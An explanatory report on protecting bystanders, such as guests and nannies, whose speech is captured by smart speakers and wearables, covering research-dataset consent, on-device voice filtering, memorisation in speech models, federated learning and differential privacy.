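HomeBank is an online collection of thousands of day-long recordings. According to *HomeBank* (VanDam, Warlaumont and MacWhinney, 2026), a family agrees to take part, a child wears a small recorder from morning to evening, and the researchers process the sound. Developers have used the recordings to train software that identifies events in such audio. Anyone can download the public recordings, but most of the collection is open only to members, who must show that they have had ethics training.

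Before researchers make a HomeBank recording public, a trained reviewer listens to all of it. The *Vetting Manual* (VanDam, Warlaumont and colleagues, 2018) tells the reviewer to cut full names, addresses, medical details, gossip and heated arguments. First names, city names and minor arguments can usually stay. These cuts are meant to protect anyone the recording might embarrass, including people the family only talks about. Visitors therefore get some protection without having signed anything, but their voices can stay in the recording if they say nothing sensitive.

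BabyView relies more on the family's judgement. Parents give consent in one-to-one conversations with researchers, and have six months after each recording to withdraw any part of it. To get access, researchers need an agreement between their institution and the Databrary archive that forbids them to identify participants or pass on the data. The BabyView project's *Dataset* lists 1,428 hours of recordings in its second release, with a target of 4,000. Its account of consent mentions only the participating families, so a visiting grandparent apparently has to rely on the parents to remove a recording. Long and colleagues trained language and vision models on an earlier, 868-hour version.

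*Ego4D* (2021) is a much larger collection of video from wearable cameras, recorded in many countries. At Indiana University, one of the institutions involved, the ethics board let researchers assume a waiver of consent for bystanders in public places such as shops and parks. To limit the spread of COVID-19, the Indiana team required everyone in a recorded social group to belong to the same household, which also kept guests out of those groups.

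| Collection | Who agrees | Visitors and other bystanders | What researchers remove before sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeBank, public recordings | The child's family | Reviewers also cut remarks that could embarrass them | Identifying, private or embarrassing passages |
| HomeBank, members' recordings | The child's family | Members must keep recordings confidential | Sometimes nothing, because full review is often impossible |
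| BabyView | The child's family | The account of consent mentions only families | Anything the family withdraws within six months |
| Ego4D at Indiana University | Participants | Assumed waiver in public places | Identifying details, where relevant |

The people who wore cameras for *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) gave written consent and knew that the researchers would publish their recordings. The researchers only "encouraged" them to get agreement from family and friends who might appear. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which used infants' head cameras, describes sharing the raw videos as unethical. The researchers plan to share footage with masked faces or no identifiable faces instead. An experimenter also visited each home to go through video with the parent and delete anything the parent asked to remove.

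*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a dataset about young children's social behaviour drawn from three existing video collections, is more cautious still. For two of the collections, the researchers publish only their annotations and basic information about the clips, not the videos. For the third, which comes from a coaching programme for parents, they publish nothing. Device makers could similarly share labels or measurements within the company and restrict access to the sound, though they would still need to justify the original recording.

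Makers could also separate their consent questions, as researchers do. DARCLE recommends one form for taking part in a study and another for sharing the recordings, with about three options for sharing, including not sharing at all. The maker of a smart speaker could likewise ask separate questions about using the device, storing recordings, human review and training. DARCLE also discusses waiting until after the recording to ask about sharing, so that people know what they said before they decide, but they may then feel pressure not to disappoint the researcher.

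HomeBank's form of review would be hard to copy on a commercial scale. Reviewers have fully checked only 11 of the 166 day-long recordings in one of its collections, though all 166 are available to members. By the earlier estimate, false wakes on 100 million devices would produce about 270,000 hours of audio a month. A maker would need almost 1,700 people, each working 160 hours a month, just to listen to all of it once, and they would hear the conversations that the guests had not agreed to share.

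## Filtering out bystanders before anything leaves the device

A device maker that can't ask every guest for permission can try to keep their speech out of its recordings. On-device filtering removes or blocks speech before the maker receives anything. Federated learning also keeps recordings on the device, but the model still learns from them.

Sound can pass through several filters in turn. A wake-word detector controls when recording starts, and a second program can check whether somebody is talking to the device. Other software can compare the voice with the owner's, separate the owner's voice from other sounds, remove all speech or disguise the speaker.

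### False acceptances and false rejections

A *false acceptance* happens when a filter passes speech it should have blocked, such as a guest's conversation. A *false rejection* happens when it blocks speech it should have passed, such as the owner's request. A false wake is a false acceptance by a wake-word detector.

Most filters give each recording a score and pass it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose recordings of the owner alone score between 0.6 and 1, and recordings with a guest score between 0 and 0.7. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 will misclassify some recordings. Raising it blocks more recordings with guests but loses more of the owner's requests, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the maker needs a model whose scores for the two kinds of recordings overlap less.

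*A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) shows both effects in one system. After the first stage of training, the system accepted 54.2% of genuine commands and rejected 98.1% of the recordings it was meant to ignore. After the third stage, it accepted 86.1% but rejected only 90.7%. A fourth stage raised both figures, to 90.5% and 91.6%.

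Researchers often summarise a system by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. This makes systems easy to compare, but a maker can choose a different threshold. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* caps false acceptances at 1% in one of its tests and picks the threshold with the fewest false rejections. A cap suits bystanders better because a false acceptance harms the guest, while a false rejection means the owner has to repeat a request or the maker loses a training clip.

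### Stricter wake-word detection

A wake-word detector repeatedly scores short stretches of sound for the wake word. The wearable in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) scores one second of audio every half second. Its designers chose a threshold that favoured few false activations, because a user can repeat a wake word that the device missed. This also protects bystanders, though having to repeat the wake word causes the owner some irritation.

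A device can also check each trigger itself with a larger model, instead of leaving the second check to the maker's server. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model small enough to run on the device, which was trained partly to imitate a model about 16 times its size. Its equal error rate was 1.05% when the wake phrase was "Hey" and a name, about four times as high (4.19%) for the name alone, and 8.70% for follow-up requests with no wake word.

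Multiplying the error rates of the two checks would probably underestimate how many false wakes remain, because sounds that fool the first detector resemble the wake word and so are likely to fool the second one too. Of 2.4 false wakes a month from the first check, about 0.02 would remain if the second wrongly accepted 1% of them, but 1.2 would remain if it accepted half.

Even with a perfect wake-word detector, a device would record a guest who talks in the background of a genuine request. Devices probably record guests this way more often than through false activations.

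### Detecting whether speech is addressed to the device

Follow-up listening needs another way to separate requests from conversation. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, describe a filter by the company Attention Labs that works before anything is transcribed:

1. If the device has at least two microphones, the software locates the main voice and suppresses sound from other directions, such as a television.
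2. A small neural network scores how the person is speaking. People tend to address devices more loudly and slowly, and at a higher pitch, than they address each other.
3. A second network adjusts the score using the previous eight seconds of interaction. It keeps the score high if somebody has just spoken to the device, and lowers it in the middle of a conversation between people.

The third step matters because "turn that on" sounds much the same whether the speaker is talking to the device or to a partner. In a version that also used a camera, removing this step cut the system's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.57. F1 combines false acceptances and missed requests into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

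Without a camera, the filter wrongly passed 3.8% of the talk between people and missed 17% of requests. The 3.8% matters because people talk to each other far more than to a device. Kim and colleagues estimate that a home speaker picks up about 100 stretches of speech in an active hour, of which about eight are requests. The filter would pass 3.5 of the other 92, along with 6.6 requests, so about a third of what it sent would be private conversation. With two such hours a day, it would send about 210 pieces of conversation a month, compared with 2.4 false wakes. A maker should therefore use such a filter after a wake word, not in place of one.

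The false-acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was playing, apparently in the version with a camera. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.82 reduced the rate to 3.4%, while the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.92. The company tested its own system on private recordings, which contained only about 4.8 hours of speech addressed to a device.

Addressee detection also lets a guest's deliberate request through, as it should so that the device can answer. To keep that request out of training, the device has to identify whose voice it is.

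### Matching a voice to the owner

During *enrolment*, the owner records some speech and the software turns it into a voiceprint. *Personal VAD* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early Google system for voice activity detection (VAD) that uses this voiceprint to classify sound as no speech, the owner's speech or somebody else's speech. The system makes a new decision every hundredth of a second, so a device can cut a guest's half of a conversation and keep the owner's.

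The smallest version of the system scored 0.955 out of 1 for how reliably it picked out the owner's speech in clean recordings, and 0.916 in recordings with added noise and echo. The researchers simulated conversations by joining recordings of different people reading aloud. These conversations didn't include people talking over each other, as they do at dinner.

*Personal VAD 2.0* (Ding, Rikhye and colleagues, 2022) describes software meant to work for people who have not enrolled as well as those who have. That is sensible for a product, but without a voiceprint the software cannot identify its owner's voice and would presumably let everyone's speech through. Guests would then have no protection in a household that skips enrolment.

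*Target Speaker Identification* (Burke, 2026) describes a more recent version built from freely available models. The software divides the sound by speaker, then compares each voice with the one it is looking for. On 17 episodes of the radio programme *This American Life*, it correctly excluded 95% to 98% of speech by people other than the host. It would probably do worse on recordings from a smart speaker in a kitchen, because a radio host has a good microphone and rarely talks over guests.

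Enrolment can also go wrong. Owners may record only a few seconds of speech. *Adaptive Speaker Embedding Self-Augmentation for Personal Voice Activity Detection with Short Enrollment* (2026) improves such short samples by adding the owner's speech from the mixed recording. If the software picks the wrong speech, it can add a bystander's voice to the owner's profile. *Attendance-guided speaker enrollment across meetings* (2026) calls this *contamination* and warns that it corrupts later decisions.

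The risk is greater when a device builds profiles from speech that nobody has labelled, which *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) calls *passive enrolment*. A nanny who speaks near the device every day could end up in her employer's profile, and the filter would then pass her voice as her employer's. When choosing training data, a maker should use only voices that people enrolled deliberately.

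### Extracting one voice from a mixture

Speaker matching can discard a clip or cut it between speakers, but it can't separate two people talking at once. Extraction software tries to do that. *VoiceFilter-Lite* (Wang, Lopez Moreno and colleagues at Google, 2020) describes how it works. The software divides sound into short slices of time and bands of frequency. For each piece, a network that has the owner's voiceprint produces a number between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the piece by that number. Pieces of the owner's speech stay almost unchanged, while pieces of anyone else's nearly disappear.

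When another voice competed with the user's, Google's filter cut the speech recogniser's word error rate from 56.5% to 31.4%. But Google designed it for accuracy, and two of the design choices are bad for privacy. During training, the researchers penalised removing too much of the user's voice more heavily than leaving in somebody else's. *Multi-user VoiceFilter-Lite via Attentive Speaker Embedding* (2021) explains that the software also switches the filter off when voices don't overlap, so the voice of a guest who replies after the owner has finished speaking passes through unfiltered. A filter meant to protect bystanders needs to penalise leaving in other people's voices more heavily than removing too much of the user's, and to stay on when voices don't overlap.

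Newer software lets much less background speech through. *VoxLock* (Siddiqui, 2026) tested an open extraction model on 400 excerpts from real meetings. While only other people were talking, the model cut the background words reaching the transcript from about 98 a minute to 1.2. However, the participants wore headsets, so each person's own voice was much louder than everyone else's.

VoxLock takes its voice sample from the conversation itself, which is convenient for telephone calls but awkward in a home. In live use, it passes all sound unchanged until it has collected three seconds of speech. A typical false wake lasts up to four seconds, so most or all of it would leave the device unfiltered. If a guest speaks first and loudest, the software may keep the guest's voice and remove the owner's. When Siddiqui deliberately gave it the wrong person's voice, background words rose to 14.6 a minute.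 Having the owner record a sample in advance would avoid the wait and make this mix-up less likely.

Results from distant microphones are less encouraging. *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 extraction systems on real conversations in Mandarin and English. A new part of the test included recordings from homes, cafés, meetings and cars. The average error rate in transcripts of the extracted speech ranged from 54% to 73% depending on the microphones, though the best systems did better. Errors were most frequent when the microphone was farthest from the people talking, and a smart speaker across the kitchen is more like that microphone than like a headset.

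Some language models now process audio directly, and a maker could tell such a model to ignore bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models about recordings of a main speaker and a bystander, with instructions to answer only questions about the main speaker. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer overall without special training, correctly declined 59% of questions about the bystander. A system that first tried to separate the voices correctly declined 49%. One model declined 87%, but it also failed most questions about the main speaker.

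Special training raised the best result to 96%. These models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better without that training. But declining to answer is different from filtering, because the model still receives the bystander's words. If it runs on the maker's servers, those words have already left the home. When the researchers removed "I don't know" from the possible answers, one of the specially trained models got 55% of the bystander questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

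### Removing speech and keeping other sounds

A device that listens for smoke alarms, coughing or falls doesn't need to record what people say. Kirigami, an earlier system, deletes segments that probably contain speech and keeps the rest for recognising household activities. Its designers also showed that storing sound in less detail isn't enough to protect speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) reports that speech recognisers adapted to such data could still recover speech from it, with an average word error rate of about 44%.

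Deleting whole segments that contain speech also deletes the other sounds in them. Nicolaou and Efstratiou encountered this problem in a project in three care homes, where residents and carers worried about their conversations being recorded. The system stopped recording whenever it detected speech, so a radio in the background could make it miss much of a resident's day.

The researchers' newer filter suppresses the speech in a recording and leaves the other sounds. In a test with fairly loud speech, a speech recogniser recovered 89.0% of the words before filtering and 5.2% after. Chance matches alone would have produced 2.2%. On recordings from a home, activity-recognition software scored 0.80 out of 1 on the original sounds without added speech, 0.66 after this filter, and 0.05 when the device muted all speech.

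The filter was trained on public recordings of speech mixed with household sounds, so no one had to record conversations in the homes it was meant to protect. Other makers can train their filters the same way, without collecting bystanders' speech.

The filter left more detectable speech when two people talked at once, and it did not completely hide who was speaking. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who trains a recogniser on filtered sound. That method worked against other formats in the Kirigami research.

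Another approach is to record less. *AnomaSense* (2026) limits each audio request to one second and masks any speech in it. The earlier SAMoSA system reduces audio detail until speech is largely unintelligible. These methods suit sensors but are useless for improving speech recognition, because they remove the speech the maker wants to train on.

### Disguising voices

Voice disguise, which researchers call speaker anonymisation, changes how a person sounds but keeps what they say. *LiveAnon* (2026) does this as people talk, and in its tests converts every speaker to the same target voice. This could stop a reviewer from recognising a guest by voice, but the reviewer would still hear private details, such as what the guest says about their divorce. If the guest gives their name and address, the disguise does very little to hide their identity.

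Researchers test a disguise by having software try to match disguised recordings to known speakers, so a high error rate is good. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains that an equal error rate of 0% means the software identifies everyone, and 50% means it is only guessing.

Some of the high error rates reported in the past came from weak attacks. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues invited teams to break existing disguises. The best attacks cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44%, which would lower a rate of 40% to between 22% and 30%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) notes that timing and rhythm can still reveal a speaker after the sound of the voice has changed. A maker can use disguise as extra protection for people who have agreed to training,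 but it is a poor substitute for removing bystanders from the recordings.

### Cost on a small device

Most of these filters run on modest hardware, except for the newest extraction software:

| Filter | Size | Reported speed or processing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detector in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* | Fits a microcontroller | About 370 milliseconds on an 80 MHz chip |
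| Apple's second check, Chi and colleagues | About 5 million parameters | Designed for on-device use |
| Addressee detection, Kim and colleagues | Under 20 MB in total | Typically 38 milliseconds on an embedded processor, using sound only |
| Speaker matching, Personal VAD | 130 KB | Designed for on-device use |
| Speaker extraction, VoiceFilter-Lite | 2.2 MB | Runs in real time on the device |
| Speaker extraction, Siddiqui | 27 million parameters | 77% of one thread of a server processor |

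Extraction that generates the voice afresh takes even more computing power. *StarTSE* (2026) reports its speed on graphics cards, and even a powerful consumer card needs about a quarter of a second for each second of sound. A cheap speaker has no comparable processor. But filtering for training doesn't have to happen immediately. A speaker could answer the request first, hold the clip and run a slower filter overnight, if it can answer without sending the clip to its maker. If the answer requires a server, the maker would have to discard the unfiltered copy sent there and train only on the filtered one.

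### One gate and 240 recordings

Take the earlier estimate of 240 recordings per device per month, and suppose that 36 contain a bystander and 204 contain only the owner. A speaker-matching gate wrongly passes 5% of the first group and wrongly rejects 5% of the second. The result is:

- 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 recordings with a bystander get through
- 204 × 0.05 = 10.2 recordings of the owner alone are lost
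- 193.8 + 1.8 = 195.6 recordings remain for training
- 1.8 ÷ 195.6 = 0.9% of the remaining set contains a bystander

Moving the threshold changes the balance. All the error rates in this table are assumptions:

| Threshold | Bystander clips wrongly passed | Owner clips wrongly rejected | Bystander clips kept | Owner clips lost | Share of kept set with a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 0% | 36 | 0 | 15% |
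| Low | 15% | 1% | 5.4 | 2 | 2.6% |
| Middle | 5% | 5% | 1.8 | 10.2 | 0.9% |
| High | 1% | 20% | 0.4 | 40.8 | 0.2% |

Across ten million devices, the middle threshold would let through 18 million recordings with bystanders every month, or 216 million a year. It would also discard 102 million recordings that contained only owners. The high threshold would let through only 3.6 million recordings with bystanders a month and still leave the maker with more than 1.6 billion recordings of owners.

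With that much data, a maker can lose a fifth of its owners' clips and still have enough for training. Ignoring a fifth of their requests would be unacceptable, so the device should use a separate, lower threshold for answering. The lost clips won't be a random sample, because a strict filter is likely to reject more recordings from noisy homes and from people whose voices it matches poorly. The maker should compare rejection rates between groups and make up the difference with recordings from paid volunteers.

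### Cases that filters handle badly

A false-acceptance rate of 5% is optimistic when people talk over each other. *Closing the Gap between Single-User and Multi-User VoiceFilter-Lite* (2022) reports that speaker matching tends to fail when background speech overlaps with the user's. Even when matching works, a gate that checks only for the owner's voice will pass these clips, because the owner is speaking. To filter training data, the gate has to establish that nobody else is speaking. If 24 of the 36 bystander clips contain overlapping speech and half of those get through, the gate would pass 12.6 bystander clips a month instead of 1.8, and 6% of the training set would contain a bystander.

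Relatives can sound alike. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) compared the voices of celebrities and their families. The best of the three matchers tested had an equal error rate of 5.3% for unrelated people and 9.8% for relatives, and it did especially poorly on same-gender siblings. The overall rate was 5.4%, because relatives made up only 3.4% of the comparisons between different people. In a home, a large share of the other voices belong to family members, so a device maker that quotes an overall rate could understate its filter's error rate by almost half.

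Young children are difficult for a different reason. *ChildMandarin* (2024), a collection of speech by children aged three to five, notes that their undeveloped voices can hide the features that distinguish speakers. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports that matching babies' cries lags far behind matching adults' speech. If a parent enrols a seven-year-old, the gate may therefore also accept the child's friends. Discarding every voice that sounds like a child's would be safer at a birthday party, but it would also discard some adults' voices.

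One person's voice can change too. In *Speech After Gender* (2024), two matchers had equal error rates below 1% on standard tests, but 21.5% and 29% on recordings of people who varied their voices. A device could stop recognising an owner whose voice changes during gender transition. The maker would then lose some training clips, and the owner would also lose the use of the speaker if the gate controls who gets an answer.

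Filtering by voice doesn't protect absent people whom the owner mentions. If an owner says "remind me to drive Dana to chemotherapy", the filter would keep the request because the voice is the owner's, even though it contains private information about Dana. Dana was never near the device, so is not a bystander in the usual sense. To keep such remarks out of training, the device would have to examine the words, as HomeBank's reviewers do when they cut medical details and gossip. It would be simpler to exclude whole types of request, such as messages and reminders.

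A device has to analyse guests' voices before it can exclude them. A conventional matcher calculates their voiceprints, which may trigger voiceprint law, but other designs analyse less. The smallest version of Personal VAD combines the owner's stored voiceprint directly with the incoming sound and produces only the probabilities of its three classes. It never creates a description that could be used to recognise the guest on another visit. A maker could also use software that counts voices without identifying them and discard every clip with more than one voice, but clips of a guest speaking alone would still be kept.

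### Testing a maker's claim

No independent test of bystander filtering on Alexa+ or Gemini for Home seems to exist. An outsider could carry out part of one without the maker's help:

1. Recruit people to play the owner and the guests, with everyone's agreement, and enrol only the owner. Give the guests scripted facts that appear nowhere else, such as an invented appointment number. Zhan and colleagues used scripts in a similar way for the real-life half of their test.
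2. Record how much data the device sends, and when. Encryption hides the content, but a device that sends a burst of data each time a guest speaks alone has not blocked the guest. Monitoring should continue for several days, because a device may upload sound later.
3. Look for the planted facts in the owner's history and in any data the maker provides on request, and ask the assistant about them.

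A planted fact that turns up proves a leak, but finding none is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a maker may keep data it doesn't show to owners, as Amazon allegedly did with children's transcripts. Measuring traffic also can't show whether extraction works, since a clip with one voice removed is as long as the original.

The test needs many recordings. If none of 300 bystander clips leaks, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With 30 clips, the tester could only be that confident that the rate is below about 10%. The 300 should include relatives, overlapping speech and people far from the microphone, because a filter that works on easy clips may still fail at a real dinner.

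To test extraction or speech removal, outsiders need to hear the filter's output. A maker could publish the software, as Siddiqui did with VoxLock's model, code and scores for each file, or give a laboratory access to the sound just before the device encrypts it. Kim and colleagues offer only a five-hour sample of their private test recordings.

Testers should also keep their recordings and scoring methods secret until the maker has submitted its filter. In the REAL-TSE challenge, Wang and colleagues disqualified a team that had made tiny changes to its audio to raise two automatic scores without improving the extraction. A single measure can mislead even when nobody is cheating. In one of Nicolaou and Efstratiou's tests, a speech detector found speech in at most 2.5% of the moments when somebody was talking, yet a recogniser still recovered up to 6.6% of the words. A good test would therefore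 use several detectors, a speech recogniser and human listeners. It would also repeat the measurements after software updates, which can change the filter or its threshold.

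## Limiting what the model retains and deleting what should not have been kept

Filters make mistakes, so some bystanders' speech will reach training. In the earlier example, a gate with 5% error rates, running on ten million devices, still let through 18 million recordings with bystanders a month. A maker can limit how much a model learns from any one home and delete recordings it should not have kept. Deleting the audio may not be enough, because a model can retain part of what the recording contained.

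### What speech models retain

A model *memorises* particular training examples when it retains them in a form that someone can recover or detect. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), Amid, Thakkar and colleagues tested a speech recogniser trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. They silenced a name in a sentence from the training data and checked what the recogniser wrote in its place. It wrote the correct name 11.8% of the time, and some name from the training data 55.2% of the time. In sentences outside the training data, it got the name right only 0.9% of the time, so lucky guesses explain little of the 11.8%.

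In a household recording, the missing word could be the name of a guest who has cancer. The risk is probably lower for household recordings than for audiobooks, because a novel repeats its characters' names, while a guest's name may occur in only one clip.

A model can memorise speech even if nobody transcribes it. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) trained a model on sound alone, then taught it to transcribe using separate recordings that did not contain the names they would try to recover. They still recovered the exact name from the finished recogniser in about 1.5% of the training sentences they tried. When they removed sentences containing names before the first stage, the figure fell to 0.3% or less. Discarding transcripts and keeping the audio is therefore not a safe way to train on private conversations.

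Repetition makes a model much more likely to memorise what it is trained on. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) trained a model that answers spoken questions on invented facts about some 800 fictitious people, such as their phone numbers and salaries. When new voices asked for those facts, the model answered correctly 1.3% of the time after five passes through the training data, 19.5% after 20 passes and 49.4% after 40. A model is more likely to reveal a nanny's phone number that her employer reads out every week than a guest's single remark about a divorce.

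Other researchers have looked for traces of individual recordings in audio language models, with weaker results. They use *membership inference*, a method for inferring whether a model's training data included a particular recording. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) showed that high scores can be misleading on membership tests, which try to detect whether a recording was used in training. On one popular speech collection, the test scored 0.94 for one model, but a simple classifier that never used the model scored almost 1 because the training recordings sounded different from the others. On two collections without such differences, the membership test scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

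Scores were somewhat higher on a third collection, VoxPopuli, at 0.62 and 0.68 for the two models. They fell to about 0.5 when a synthetic voice read the same words. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models had retained the link between a person's voice and what they said. That would matter to a guest, but the evidence is uncertain because the recordings in this collection also differed somewhat in sound.

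In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by randomly choosing which of 1,285 recordings to use for training. Their method scored at most 0.60 when the tester had only the recording, and about 0.82 when the tester also knew the questions and answers used in training. A guest would not know the questions and answers, and usually would not have the recording either.

Some people can be easy to detect even when the average score is low. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, a 2021 Amazon study by Shah, Szurley and colleagues, used membership inference on speech recognisers. Against a model trained to resist it, the test was right only 52% of the time overall, but it could predict membership for 25.3% of speakers with a precision above 75%. A maker should therefore report results for the most exposed speakers as well as the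 average.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices train copies of a model and send the changes to a server, while the recordings stay where they are. Google used it to train a wake-word detector on Android phones in 2022, as Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022), in *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, describe:

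1. A user agrees to save audio on the phone to help improve Google's speech technology. The phone then stores a short clip whenever the Assistant activates or nearly activates, and deletes it after 63 days.
2. When the phone is charging, idle and on an unmetered network, the server can include it in a group of 400 phones and send it the current model.
3. Google's staff can't listen to the clips, so a model already trained on Google's servers labels them. The phone leaves out clips with unreliable labels, which removes about 60% of the data.
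4. The phone trains its copy of the model on the remaining clips and uploads the changed numerical settings.
5. The server combines the 400 updates, adjusts the shared model and begins another round. Training takes up to 2,000 rounds, or about a week.

The best version combined this process with ordinary training on Google's servers. Google estimated false wakes from what users did after each activation, and by that measure the new model had 19% to 23% fewer than the existing one. The effect on genuine activations was unclear, somewhere between a 10% fall and a 4% rise. The phones stored recordings of mistakes and near-mistakes, which often contain people who were not talking to the phone, and only the phone's user had opted in. The median phone held 175 clips with an average length of 1.7 seconds, or about five minutes of sound. In a separate study, 117 users played back and labelled nearly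 12,000 clips from their own phones, so they could hear whatever bystanders had said in them.

Federated training also did not keep all the audio on the phone. Google judged labels partly by whether its server had accepted the wake word, so the server must have received audio from at least some activations. A smart speaker that relies on a second check in the cloud would also send some audio out of the home.

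Newer assistants need larger models, and researchers are starting to use federated learning to train them. In *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR*, Ali and Falavigna (2026) report competitive error rates for a recogniser trained this way and built around a language model. Such models put a heavier load on a cheap speaker than Google's wake-word detector, which had only about 320,000 parameters.

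### What updates can reveal

An update contains the changes that a device's recordings made to the model, and it can reveal something about the people recorded. In *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) identified the speaker in a training clip from the update alone.

In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could infer a person's characteristics from that person's model update. They trained copies of three speech models on public recordings of people whose characteristics they knew, then compared an unknown person's update with the results. They could distinguish native from non-native speakers 80% to 100% of the time, and people aged 18 to 24 from people aged 35 to 44 at least 94% of the time. They did little better than chance at telling men from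 women.

The researchers suspected that unfamiliar accents cause larger, more distinctive changes to a model. After they trained the base model on 137 samples covering ten accents, their method identified each of those accents at most 20% of the time, down from at least 90%. Accents still missing from the training data remained easy to identify. A migrant nanny whose accent is missing could therefore stand out in the update from her employer's smart speaker, which would also recognize her speech poorly for the same reason.

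These tests used one sentence per update, and in the accent and age tests every speaker read the same text. A real update mixes many clips, which should make such inferences harder. A maker can reduce the risk further with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined update from many devices. The combined update can still affect what the finished model memorises.

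### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one part of the training data can change the finished model. A training procedure *M* meets the standard if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit, and any set *R* of possible trained models:

*Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ*

The left side is the chance of getting one of those models when the unit's data is included. The right side limits it to *e^ε* times the chance without that data, plus a tiny allowance *δ*. The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped. A smaller epsilon (*ε*) means stronger protection, and if *ε* and *δ* were both zero, including the data would not change the chance.

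To provide differential privacy in federated training, a maker usually first *clips* the updates, shrinking any above a set size so that no device can change the model too much in one round. The maker then adds random noise to hide the change that remains. Google's wake-word team clipped updates but did not describe adding noise, and clipping alone does not provide differential privacy.

The unit determines who gets the protection. If the unit is one clip, the guarantee covers the effect of only one clip, but a partner may be in hundreds. If the unit is one device, *D′* leaves out everything the device recorded, including every word from people heard only on that device. A dinner guest then gets the same guarantee as the owner, without needing an account or a voiceprint. If the household has three smart speakers, the maker should count them as one unit, or a partner heard on all three will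 get weaker protection.

**A nanny in three homes.** Suppose a nanny works for three families, each with one speaker, and the maker guarantees an epsilon of 2 per device. To compare a model trained on all her recordings with one trained on none, remove one home at a time:

- Removing the first home can change the probability by a factor of up to *e²*, or about 7.4.
- Removing the second raises the limit to *e² × e² = e⁴*, or about 55.
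- Removing the third raises it to *e⁶*, or about 403.

Her guarantee therefore weakens from 2 to 6, and the bound on how far the model can shift someone's odds rises from about 7 to about 400. The allowance *δ* also grows to about 63 times its original size.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that the training data included the nanny. Ignoring *δ*, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most 7% if she worked in one home, and at most 80% if she worked in three. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker might learn much less. But the guarantee is weakest for people who work in the most homes, and they have the least say over the speakers there.

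The maker could give her a total epsilon of 2 across three homes by setting epsilon to about 0.67 per device, but this would add more noise for everyone. A more precise solution is to attribute each recording to everyone in it. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for data such as email in *It's My Data Too*. If Alice writes to Bob about his recovery from surgery, protection based only on the sender may not cover Bob. Their method counts the message as both people's data and limits how many messages involving each person can be used in training.

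This is hard to apply to household audio. An email lists its sender and recipients, but the maker would have to compare voiceprints across customers' accounts to discover that the voice in three kitchens belongs to one nanny. Ganesh and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with faces in photographs, and suggest making an assumption about how much data each person contributes. The maker could assume that hardly anyone is recorded in more than, say, five homes, and set the noise accordingly. Anyone recorded in more homes than that would have weaker protection.

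### The cost in accuracy

Apple has published the most detailed results for speech recognition. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, started with a model trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. They then simulated federated training on about 1,600 hours of volunteers' recordings:

| Training | Word error rate | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
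| Audiobooks only | 61.2% | Not applicable |
| Federated, no noise | 19.1% | No guarantee |
| Federated, moderate noise | 20.4% to 21.2% | 7.2, with about 70 million users |
| Federated, more noise | 23.7% to 25.0% | 4.5, with about 7 million users |
| All data on one server | 17.8% | No guarantee |

Adding moderate noise therefore raised the error rate by only one or two percentage points. The increase was this small largely because each layer of the model had its own clipping limit. With one limit for the whole model, the same noise produced an error rate of 31.1%.

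But the epsilons are extrapolations. The experiment had 34,753 users, and at that size the moderate noise would give an epsilon of about 120 million, which is no protection. Pelikan and colleagues assumed that a company could include about 200,000 devices in each round and that accuracy would stay the same. Amazon and Google have enough devices to make this plausible, but a small toy maker doesn't.

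An epsilon of 7.2 is also a loose limit, allowing the odds to shift by a factor of more than 1,300. For the nanny in three homes, epsilon would rise to 21.6 and the factor to over two billion, which is too loose a limit to be useful to her. Apple's simulation treated each speaker as a separate user, but a home device records several people, and some people talk near several devices.

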